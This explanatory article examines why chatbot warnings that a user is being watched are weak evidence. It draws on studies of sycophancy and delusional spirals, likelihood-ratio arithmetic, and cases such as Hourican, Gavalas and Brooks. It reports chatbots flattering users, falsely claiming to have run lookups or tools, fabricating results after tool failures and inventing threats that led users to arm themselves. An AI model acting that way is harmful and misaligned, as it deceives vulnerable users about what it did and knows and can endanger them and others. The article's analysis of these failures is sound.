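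Files may hold information that the user hasn't understood. A list of the apps on a phone might include a known spyware product, and a log from a home router might show an unfamiliar device on the network. A photograph of a parked car shows that a car with that licence plate was in the street, but not who owns the car or why they parked there.

*Connected tools* can make the biggest difference, because they bring in facts that neither the user nor the model had. A chatbot with access to someone's email could find an alert about a login from a strange device. Web search can turn up personal details about private people. Bitdefender's *Privacy concerns raised* reports that when Futurism reporters gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures, it returned correct current home addresses for ten of them. So a chatbot that states a user's home address may have looked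 it up, and the address is no sign that anyone has been following them.

A chatbot can also have access to a tool without having used it. In July 2026 a federal court in California relied on a similar distinction in a lawsuit about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet. Inside Class Actions explains that the plaintiffs had to plausibly allege what Gemini actually did, not just what it could have read. A user who reads "I checked your account activity" should likewise want to know whether the chatbot did so. Some apps display a log of the system's searches and tool calls, which is better evidence than the chatbot's own statement.

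### How a warning can arise without evidence

A language model writes by continuing the text it has received, and it can follow a worried message with a warning even if no evidence supports it. Often the warning is just sycophancy, as when a user suspects a former partner and the chatbot agrees.

Some models go further than agreeing. Luke Nicholls, a researcher at the City University of New York, gave five chatbots conversations with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which republishes an investigation by The Observer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o would agree with a delusional message, while Grok 4.1 would agree and add something new. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 consistently responded safely. A chatbot that only agrees with a frightened user repeats the suspicion they already had, but one that elaborates can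 supply a culprit and a motive they had never thought of.

Elaboration of this kind is normal in fiction. Nicholls found that Grok often classified disturbing messages as role play and never checked whether the user was playing. According to Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed*, he told the BBC that an AI may start to treat a user's life like the plot of a novel. In a thriller, an unfamiliar van outside the hero's house usually signals danger. A warning about the van would be a sensible next line in the thriller, but the same words are a false alarm if the reader takes them as a report about their own street.

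Plots of this kind also imply that anyone who discovers a secret has enemies who want to keep it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 study of real conversations, describes a user who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious and that someone was tormenting it. The chatbot dismissed the articles and other counterevidence the user brought. It then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress."

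Asking a chatbot whether it is playing a part may not help. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of intense conversations with Gemini, and his father is suing Google. According to the complaint, when Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were in a role play, it said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Google said that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play, and that Gemini had many times told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline. If both accounts are right, Gemini denied the role play while still playing its part.

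The same complaint gives an example of a chatbot claiming access it did not have. Gavalas photographed the licence plate of an SUV and sent the picture to Gemini, which allegedly replied "Plate received. Running it now" and then said the vehicle belonged to the agents who were after him and that they had followed him home. IBTimes UK reports that no lookup took place.

Researchers have reproduced this kind of invention in experiments. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, with the pictures removed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other leading models of the time confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes giving specific licence plates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Overall, it reported diseases, including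 heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than normal results.

The diagnoses may be gloomy partly because people usually write about a scan when it shows a problem. Text about tracking devices and hidden cameras may have the same slant. If so, a model that invents the contents of a photograph that failed to upload might be more likely to describe a tracker than a harmless car part, though Asadi and colleagues didn't test this.

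A chatbot can also make things up when a tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a connected system could supply, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest blood result. They forced the model to call the system, which they had set up to return nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value that the system's response didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

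How often the model misled the user depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. The model never did so when the tool returned an error, but it did 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with the word "redacted". That figure overstates the danger somewhat, because it includes replies that just repeated the useless content as if it were the answer. Some models also read missing data as "none", which could be worse for someone whose former partner is spying on them. If a security log failed to load, the chatbot might report that there were no unfamiliar logins.

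*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 study of 13 models, describes one way a model can report a result from a tool it never used. In 462 of 469 runs where commercial models never called a tool, the model had written both its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The surrounding software accepted the answer and stopped without running the request, so the result stated in the answer was only the model's prediction. The software was part of the cause, since one model called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a different interface.

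*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found replies in ordinary users' real chats saying that the system had opened links, run code or set reminders when it could not do so. Some users objected, while others carried on without comment.

Developers can reduce the problem. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, and the rate of misleading replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training cut the rate of invented descriptions when images were missing or mismatched from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models. The trained models also declined some questions about images they had received.

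### How much a warning should change the user's mind

The likelihood ratio of a warning such as "you are watched" is the chance that the source says it if it is true, divided by the chance that the source says it if it is false. To update a belief, the user multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, given everything a user has noticed, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is watching them. Suppose also that a chatbot with no tools would respond to their messages with "you are being watched" 30% of the time, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is 30% ÷ 30%, or 1, so the chance is still 1 in 10,000 after the chatbot says it.

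Now suppose that the statement comes from a source that says it 30% of the time when it is true and 0.03% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the chance rises to about 9%. The same sum is easier to follow with a million people in the user's position:

| | Watched (100 people) | Not watched (999,900 people) | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | 30 warnings | 299,970 warnings | 1 in 10,000 |
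| Source with relevant access | 30 warnings | about 300 warnings | about 1 in 11 |

The better source's warnings are more informative because it so rarely warns people who aren't being watched, though it detects no more real cases than the chatbot. Ten of every eleven of its warnings are still false, because real surveillance is so rare in this example. For a warned user to have a 50% chance of being watched, the source would have to give false alarms to only about 0.003% of people who aren't.

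Both percentages in the ratio must refer to the same conversation. Two users might send a chatbot exactly the same messages while someone is monitoring only one of their phones. Without tools, stored memories or files, the chatbot receives identical input from both, so it is equally likely to warn either of them, whether that likelihood is 3% or 95%. A frightened message may draw a warning more often than a calm one, but the user already knows how frightened they are.

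For the same reason, repeating the warning a hundred times doesn't make it more credible. The chatbot's reassurances have the same weakness. Someone whose former partner has already threatened them should start from a far higher chance of being watched than 1 in 10,000, and a chatbot that writes "nobody is watching you" based only on the conversation gives them no reason to lower it.

One important exception is that a chatbot can explain evidence the user already had but didn't understand. If it recognises an app on the user's phone as spyware, the user should become much more worried, because their earlier estimate didn't account for what the app was. In that case the evidence is the app, which the user can look up elsewhere, and they would have learned as much from a security manual.

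A chatbot becomes more like the better source when it has a tool that examines the phone and its reply depends on what the tool finds. Asadi and colleagues suggest a similar check for models that interpret images. If a model's answers to a type of question hardly change when researchers remove the image, the model isn't basing those answers on the image, however detailed its descriptions are.

### Adam Hourican

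Adam Hourican, a retired civil servant in his fifties from Northern Ireland, told his story to the BBC, which reported it around the beginning of May 2026. PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient* and Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself Because Assassins Are Coming* both retell the BBC's report, so neither independently confirms his account. xAI did not comment.

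Hourican downloaded Grok out of curiosity. After his cat died in August 2025, he began spending up to five hours a day talking to Ani, a character in the app. He lived alone and was very upset, and he found Ani kind. Within days, Ani claimed to have feelings and said that Hourican could help it become fully conscious. It told him that xAI was watching them both because of this.

After about two weeks, Ani said it had reached full consciousness and could cure cancer. Hourican had earlier told it that both his parents had died of cancer. Then, late one night, it said that xAI had sent people to kill him and shut it down. "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now," it wrote. At three in the morning, Hourican was at his kitchen table with a knife and a hammer, waiting for a van. He went outside with the hammer, but the street was quiet.

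Hourican had no history of psychosis, according to Tangermann, and he had not taken everything Ani told him on trust. Some of it matched things he could look up or see for himself.

Ani told Hourican that staff at xAI had discussed him in meetings, and gave their names. He searched for the names and found that they belonged to real employees, but this didn't show that any meeting had taken place or that any of them had heard of him. News articles and professional profiles name many employees of well-known technology companies, so a model could have got the names from its training data or a web search.

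The claim that xAI was watching may have seemed more plausible because companies process what people type to their chatbots. Gavalas's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags at Google, according to his father's complaint. But an automatic flag is very different from a meeting about one man, and neither retelling of the BBC's report suggests that Ani could see xAI's internal records.

Ani also told Hourican that xAI was using a company to watch him, and the company it named was a real one in Northern Ireland. He took this as evidence, but the company's existence did not show that xAI had hired it. A model could have produced the name from information about local businesses and his rough location, which he could have mentioned himself.

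Hourican told Ani that a drone was flying near his house, and Ani said that it belonged to the surveillance firm. His observation was evidence that someone was flying a drone nearby, but the explanation came from a chatbot that knew about the drone only because he had mentioned it. If Ani had predicted that a drone would appear over his garden at four o'clock on Tuesday, and one had, he would have had a much better reason to believe the story. A person who thinks a firm is watching them is also more likely to notice a drone and find it sinister.

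Ani later added that the drone's call sign was "red fang", that it flew at 3,000 feet and that its last signal had come from 300 yards west of Hourican's house. Precise figures can sound like instrument readings, but he had no way to check these. A small drone would be very hard to hear at that height, so the figure fits badly with the drone he had noticed buzzing nearby.

Hourican got locked out of his phone and couldn't understand why. He said this "absolutely fuelled everything that came next". But not knowing the cause was no evidence for any particular one. Mistyped passcodes and software faults can both lock people out of their phones. An attacker could also have caused the lockout, but someone who wants to monitor a phone in secret has good reason to keep it working normally.

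### Why a true detail does not verify the story

When Hourican confirmed that the employees' names were real, he ruled out one way in which Ani's story could have been false. The names would have to be real if the story were true, but how strongly they support it depends on how often a false story would also include real names. The statements in Forer's personality sketch should be judged the same way, by how often they would be true of someone the sketch wasn't written for.

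Suppose Grok uses real names in 80% of the stories it invents about xAI staff. Finding that the names are real then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which would raise the chance that the story is true from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,000. The 80% is a guess, but the ratio would be large only if invented stories rarely contained real names. Once he knew the staff names were real, the company's name should have changed his estimate even less, because a model that can supply those names can probably supply the company's too.

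Hourican's four pieces of evidence would have needed a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to raise the chance that the story was true from 1 in 10,000 to 50%. Four independent pieces, each ten times as likely if the story was true as if it was false, would be enough. None of Hourican's has a ratio close to ten. A starting chance of 1 in 10,000 is also generous for the claim that a technology company has sent killers to a retired civil servant's home.

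A model can give correct answers without access to the facts. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a standard test, it scored higher than the leading models that were given the images, and more than 10% higher than human radiologists on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of its answers. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written. Someone who checked its answers and found most of them correct would have been mistaken to conclude that it had access to the X-rays.

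### Claims that a user can test

Ani's claim that people were coming that night was different from its claims about meetings, because Hourican could find out whether anyone came. Chatbots' warnings vary a great deal in this respect:

| Claim | What the user could find out | What the chatbot could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A van will arrive tonight | Whether one arrives | Nothing, without a working camera feed |
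| There is spyware on your phone | A good deal, from an expert examination | Something, with a tool that scans the phone |
| That car belongs to federal agents | Little, without help from the authorities | The registered owner, with access to official records |
| Someone is secretly reading your messages | Little, since careful spying may leave no visible sign | Nothing from the conversation alone |
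| Company staff discussed you in a meeting | Little, since they would deny it either way | Nothing, without the company's records |

A prediction is a fair test only if the time and place are fixed beforehand. Suppose that in Ani's story, killers will arrive in a van on a particular night. If the van would fail to appear 5% of the time were the story true, and almost always were it false, an empty street cuts the odds that the story is true by a factor of about 20. But if the chatbot can explain that the killers saw the lights on and postponed the attack, an empty street is nearly as likely whether the story is true or false, and the user learns almost nothing from it.

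According to the complaint, Gemini sent Gavalas to a cargo hub near Miami airport to intercept a truck, and he went there armed with knives, but no truck came. Dataconomy reports that Gemini then told him it had broken into a file server at the Department of Homeland Security, that the federal government was investigating him, and that his father was working for a foreign spy service. Gavalas could see that no truck had come, but he had no comparable way to check these new claims.

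A failed test may also come too late to help. Another person the BBC interviewed, a Japanese neurologist known as Taka, became convinced that there was a bomb in his backpack and left the bag in a toilet at Tokyo Station, as ChatGPT had told him to. The police searched it and found nothing. Taka later stopped using ChatGPT, but his delusions grew worse, according to Asia Business Daily. But Hourican recovered after he read about other people with similar experiences and realised that he had been deluded.

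A user who tests a chatbot's claim may also find false confirmation, since vans park on residential streets every night for ordinary reasons. Hourican told the BBC that if a van had been outside his house, he would have smashed its front window with the hammer.

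## How a false belief builds up over a long conversation

Hourican had been talking to Ani for about two weeks before it told him that killers were coming. In other reported cases, the false belief also took weeks to develop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he also took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

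The process is usually described as a loop. For example, a user mentions that their phone battery drains quickly and wonders whether someone is monitoring it. The chatbot replies that the suspicion makes sense. The user takes this as a second opinion, starts looking for other signs, and notices that a colleague seems to know what they did at the weekend. When they report this, the chatbot has two odd details to work with and the user sounds surer, so it is likely to agree more firmly.

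The user's new observations are real, but the user made them while looking for suspicious events, and anyone who looks for a week will find some.

People can also do this to each other. Chandra and colleagues compare it to "co-rumination", in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. But a friend may eventually disagree or need to stop talking and sleep.

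### Fifty reality checks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times, which analysed the transcript, reported in August 2025 that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him each time.

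ChatGPT also told him that his discovery threatened the encryption that protects the internet, and urged him to warn the authorities. When hardly anyone replied to his warnings, it said that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. But officials seldom answer strangers who send them new mathematics, so he should have expected silence if his theory was worthless.

Asking for a reality check was sensible, and asking the same chatbot again may have felt careful, but it didn't help. Suppose a chatbot says "yes, this is real" to 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones. One "yes" is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%). It would raise a theory's chance of being true from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000.

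A user who treats every further "yes" as a separate piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. After 50 replies, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million:

| Times the user counts a "yes" | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance the theory seems to have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | about 192,000 | 95% |
| 50 | about 640 million | 99.998% |

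This multiplication would be correct if each answer came from a separate investigation, as if 50 laboratories had each tested the theory. But a chatbot that answers the same question again has only the same information as before, plus its own earlier answers. If the first "yes" determines every later answer, 50 yeses are exactly as likely as one, and the ratio stays at 1.5.

A user could notice this from the answers. If the answers were independent, a false theory would get about 20 denials in 50 attempts. Even a true theory would get about five, with only a 0.5% chance of getting none. So 50 reassurances in a row mostly show that the answers depend on one another.

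Few people do this arithmetic, and nobody knows what weight Brooks gave each reply, but the calculation shows how quickly a small error grows. Someone who counted each reassurance as weak evidence would be more than 50% confident in the false belief after the 23rd.

Brooks lost faith in his theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which had no access to the earlier conversation. Gemini put the chance that the theory was true at close to zero. It had no earlier praise of the theory to stay consistent with. A second chatbot is still not fully independent of the first, since developers train both on much of the same text and both have only the user's account to go on. A fresh chatbot could have told Brooks how unlikely the surveillance claim was, but it couldn't have checked it.

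### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

According to Chandra and colleagues, both Brooks and Torres came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, but kept talking to them. Wishful thinking could explain this, but Chandra and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether a perfectly logical person could fall into the same loop.

The simulated user is unsure about one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50% for each. The user and chatbot then have 100 rounds of conversation:

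1. The user states an opinion. The surer they are of an answer, the more likely they are to state it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts about the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply reports one at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
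4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The user therefore gives every report a likelihood ratio of 60% ÷ 40%, which is again 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. A user who starts at 50% reaches that point once misleading reports outnumber truthful ones by 12.

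With an impartial chatbot, the chance of that happening is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in about half the simulated conversations, because the user's first, random opinion tended to determine everything that followed. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

The chatbot in the simulation has no aim of persuading anyone. The loop arises because the user's belief affects what they say, and what they say affects the reply. If *s* is the share of replies that are sycophantic and *q* is the user's current confidence in the false answer, then

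chance that the next reply supports the false answer = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4

When half the replies are sycophantic, an undecided user has a 45% chance of getting a misleading reply, so the average reply still moves them towards the truth. But that chance passes 50% once the user is more than 60% confident in the false answer. Two misleading replies at the start raise their confidence in it to 69%, and from there the average reply raises it further. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time in tests, though those models are now old.

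Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. This led to fewer spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. A fact chosen at random supports the false answer 40% of the time. When the user states that answer and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, at least one supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). In the same way, a chatbot could tell someone who fears surveillance only true things about spyware and leave out how often phone batteries wear out.

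Warning the user also helped but didn't solve the problem. In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so constant that the user noticed it and stopped learning from the chatbot. A chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous to this user than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

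The simulation involved no real people, so it shows what can happen under its assumptions but gives little evidence of how often it does. The simulated user is "ideal" only in how they update their beliefs. In the first version, they start with a false belief about the chatbot, which causes most of the damage.

The simulation also assumes that the chatbot receives facts about the question in every round, so its impartial replies deserve some weight. This assumption matters more for claims about surveillance, because a chatbot asked who is monitoring a user's phone usually receives no such facts. Its replies would not change the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who knew this, however long the conversation lasted. The simulation therefore best describes a user who believes the chatbot has some access to the truth, even if they know it flatters them.

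### Why people trust a chatbot that agrees

Real people may be worse at discounting agreement than the simulated user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots' advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the forum had said yes. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In the version published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

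In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who spoke to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more. In a second experiment, where 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, both kinds of trust were about 6% higher for the agreeable version.

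Participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective" and "fair", and praised its "honest assessment". They mentioned objectivity about as often after speaking to the disagreeable one. Many therefore seem to have valued the chatbot's agreement as an outside opinion rather than as flattery. Agreement is more persuasive when it seems to come from outside, because an independent observer reaching the same conclusion is good evidence for it.

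The differences in trust are modest. Both versions of the chatbot were instructed to take a side, one approving and the other disapproving. Without a neutral version, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from trusting the chatbot that agreed and how much from disliking the one that criticised.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. They suggest this may be why people became less willing to make amends. The same omission could matter when a user has a suspicion, such as that a former partner is spying on them. The user needs to hear other explanations for the partner's behaviour, and an agreeable chatbot may be less likely to offer them.

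### The conversations of 19 harmed users

Experiments last minutes, so researchers need real transcripts to see what happens over weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in 81% of cases.

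The team read samples of the transcripts and drew up 28 codes, such as "the assistant claims it is sentient" or "the user expresses social isolation". They then used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three messages before it as context.

To check the model, three people independently judged each of 560 sample messages. Researchers usually measure such agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

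kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with the majority of the human judges on 77.9% of the messages. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The human judges agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.61. The model missed just 8 of the 191 messages that the human majority marked as fitting a code, but it flagged 116 that the majority rejected, so its counts are more likely to be too high than too low.

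By these counts, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The most common form was praise or encouragement, which appeared in 65% of messages, and the human judges mostly agreed with the model's labels for it. The model also labeled 37.5% of messages as giving the user or their ideas grand significance, but the judges agreed with only 4 of the 13 such labels in the sample.

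All 19 users received messages in which the chatbot claimed abilities it did not have. The model labelled 36.7% of chatbot messages this way, but this figure is also unreliable, because the judges accepted only 5 of the 14 labels in the sample. If that share held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 13%. The category is also broad, covering overconfidence about things nobody could verify and claims to feel the user's body, as well as claims to have private data. The figure for claims to be sentient is more reliable. The model found them in 21.2% of chatbot messages, and the judges accepted 13 of the 14 in the sample.

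Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them. One had been discussing science fiction with the chatbot and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. This user asked it a leading question, "There are others watching, aren't there". Another had invented a ritual greeting to check that they were still talking to the same chatbot, and believed the chatbot was building them a special AI system. The third was convinced that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that they had to kill its employees. This user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

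In all three cases, the feeling of being watched was part of a larger story. In that story, the supposed watchers had a motive, since a person with secret powers or a conscious machine would be worth watching. Someone who has accepted the story may therefore find surveillance much more likely, even without any sign of it.

The researchers chose people who had come to harm and left out transcripts with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often chatbots cause such episodes. It also has no comparison group, and chatbots may praise users nearly as often in conversations where no delusion develops.

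### How a chatbot's own messages keep a belief going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the same 19 users and tried to work out who was influencing whom. They labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. They then built a statistical model in which each such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades each turn. The model allows for influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from either to their own later messages.

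The table gives the time each influence took to fade by half, and its average effect on the odds that a message would endorse a delusion, converted from the logarithmic scale that Mehta and colleagues use:

| Earlier messages from | Later messages from | Turns to fade by half | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| User | User | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot | User | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
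| User | Chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker but became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

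These results suggest that a chatbot often keeps endorsing the false belief after the user has calmed down, because its own earlier statements are still in the conversation. After a hundred pages about a brilliant discovery, more praise for it is a likely continuation. Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, but if the chatbot were merely echoing the user, its replies would become calmer when the user's did.

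A test by The New York Times fits this explanation. Its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Brooks's conversation, cut off at several different points, and asked them to continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it in a new conversation. The earlier text seems to have made more difference than the choice of chatbot, although the test used only one man's transcript and the models are now old.

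Mehta and colleagues compared their model with one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user, and theirs fitted the data much better. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, but not that they cause it. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject for an hour will contain many delusional messages from both sides, so some of the chatbot's apparent influence may come from the subject itself. An experiment could separate the two effects, but researchers would have to deliberately encourage people's delusions.

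### How common such conversations are

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often ordinary users have conversations like these. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had Claude models read the conversations and summarise them in groups to protect users' privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for several kinds of risk. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

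One of these risks was "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) received this rating. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as saying that Claude had opened their eyes or acting on what it had told them. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. The search also covered conversations rated moderate, so this figure is not a share of the 0.076%. The researchers regard the figure as a minimum, since someone can adopt a belief without saying so. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

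The risk was highest in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. These percentages are much larger than 0.076% partly because they include moderate ratings and two other risks, that people let Claude make their moral judgements and that they let it make their decisions.

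One group of severe cases were conversations about surveillance and persecution, typically lasting 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude told users that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", that it was "100% certain", or that they had found a "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches, coincidences and social media activity as proof of conspiracies by relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence services. Users asked "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as further proof. One suspicion grew into a plot with many participants, and by then any new event could count as evidence for it.

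The model that rated these conversations had no more information about the users' lives than Claude did, so a few users may really have had a stalker. Even then, Claude's reasoning would be unsound, because a glitch that happens to everyone is poor evidence of stalking.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but the result matches what Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. This is a problem for developers, who train models partly on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to score answers in Anthropic-style training. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

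The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude, the people who rated it, or users' level of trust in it may have changed.

### Who introduces the false claim

The loop is usually described as starting with the user's suspicion, and the Claude conversations mostly support this. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, and sorted them by how the distortion arose. By far the most often, Claude validated what the user already believed. It rarely invented claims outright. In most conversations, users looked for agreement and built on it, and seldom tested whether the belief was true.

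The second most common way was "false precision", the researchers' term for specific claims about things Claude could not know. This falls somewhere between agreement and invention. Suppose a user says that a former partner might be tracking them, and the chatbot replies that there is an 85% chance he checks their location every evening. The chatbot has accepted the user's suspicion and made up the probability and the detail about evenings.

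In several reported cases, the chatbot apparently went further and introduced claims of its own. Brooks had been thinking about mathematics when ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. In one of the 19 transcripts, the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger. Hourican did not suspect xAI of watching him until Ani said it was.

These findings can all be true. News reports and lawsuits favour dramatic cases, so they are more likely to feature a chatbot that invents a conspiracy than one that agrees with a suspicion. The reported cases also mostly involve GPT-4o and Grok, while Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude. Their method could also miss some inventions. They classified summaries of groups of similar conversations, and a summary might have left out one invented claim among 50 messages of agreement.

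Mehta and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they measured how messages affected later ones, not who first made each claim. A researcher would have to go through the transcripts and record whether the user or the chatbot mentioned each false belief first.

A user and a chatbot may both contribute to a single belief. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs over months and directed them at his mother. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. No court had tested the allegations when the estate filed the suit, and the complaint presents the estate's own selection from his conversations.

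According to the complaint, Soelberg noticed that a printer in the house blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his instinct was right and that the printer was monitoring his movements. If so, the chatbot supplied an explanation for something he had already noticed and felt uneasy about. When his mother got angry with him for unplugging the printer, ChatGPT allegedly treated her anger as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance device, though people also get angry when someone unplugs an ordinary printer they were using.

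## Which people are most likely to over-trust

Many people talk to chatbots when they are lonely, worried or curious, and few of them arm themselves with a hammer because they believe killers are coming. Their risk depends partly on how much they use AI, how much they trust it, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Researchers often treat these as the same thing, but a person can be high on one and low on another. A programmer may use a chatbot all day and check every line it writes, while someone who opens one twice a year may believe whatever it says about their phone.

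### Who uses AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that, for most kinds of task, people who know less about AI want to use it more. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups, between 64% and 74% of each predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

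Two studies tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In the other, 401 people recruited online reported how often they had used AI tools over the previous six months, and those with lower test scores reported more use.

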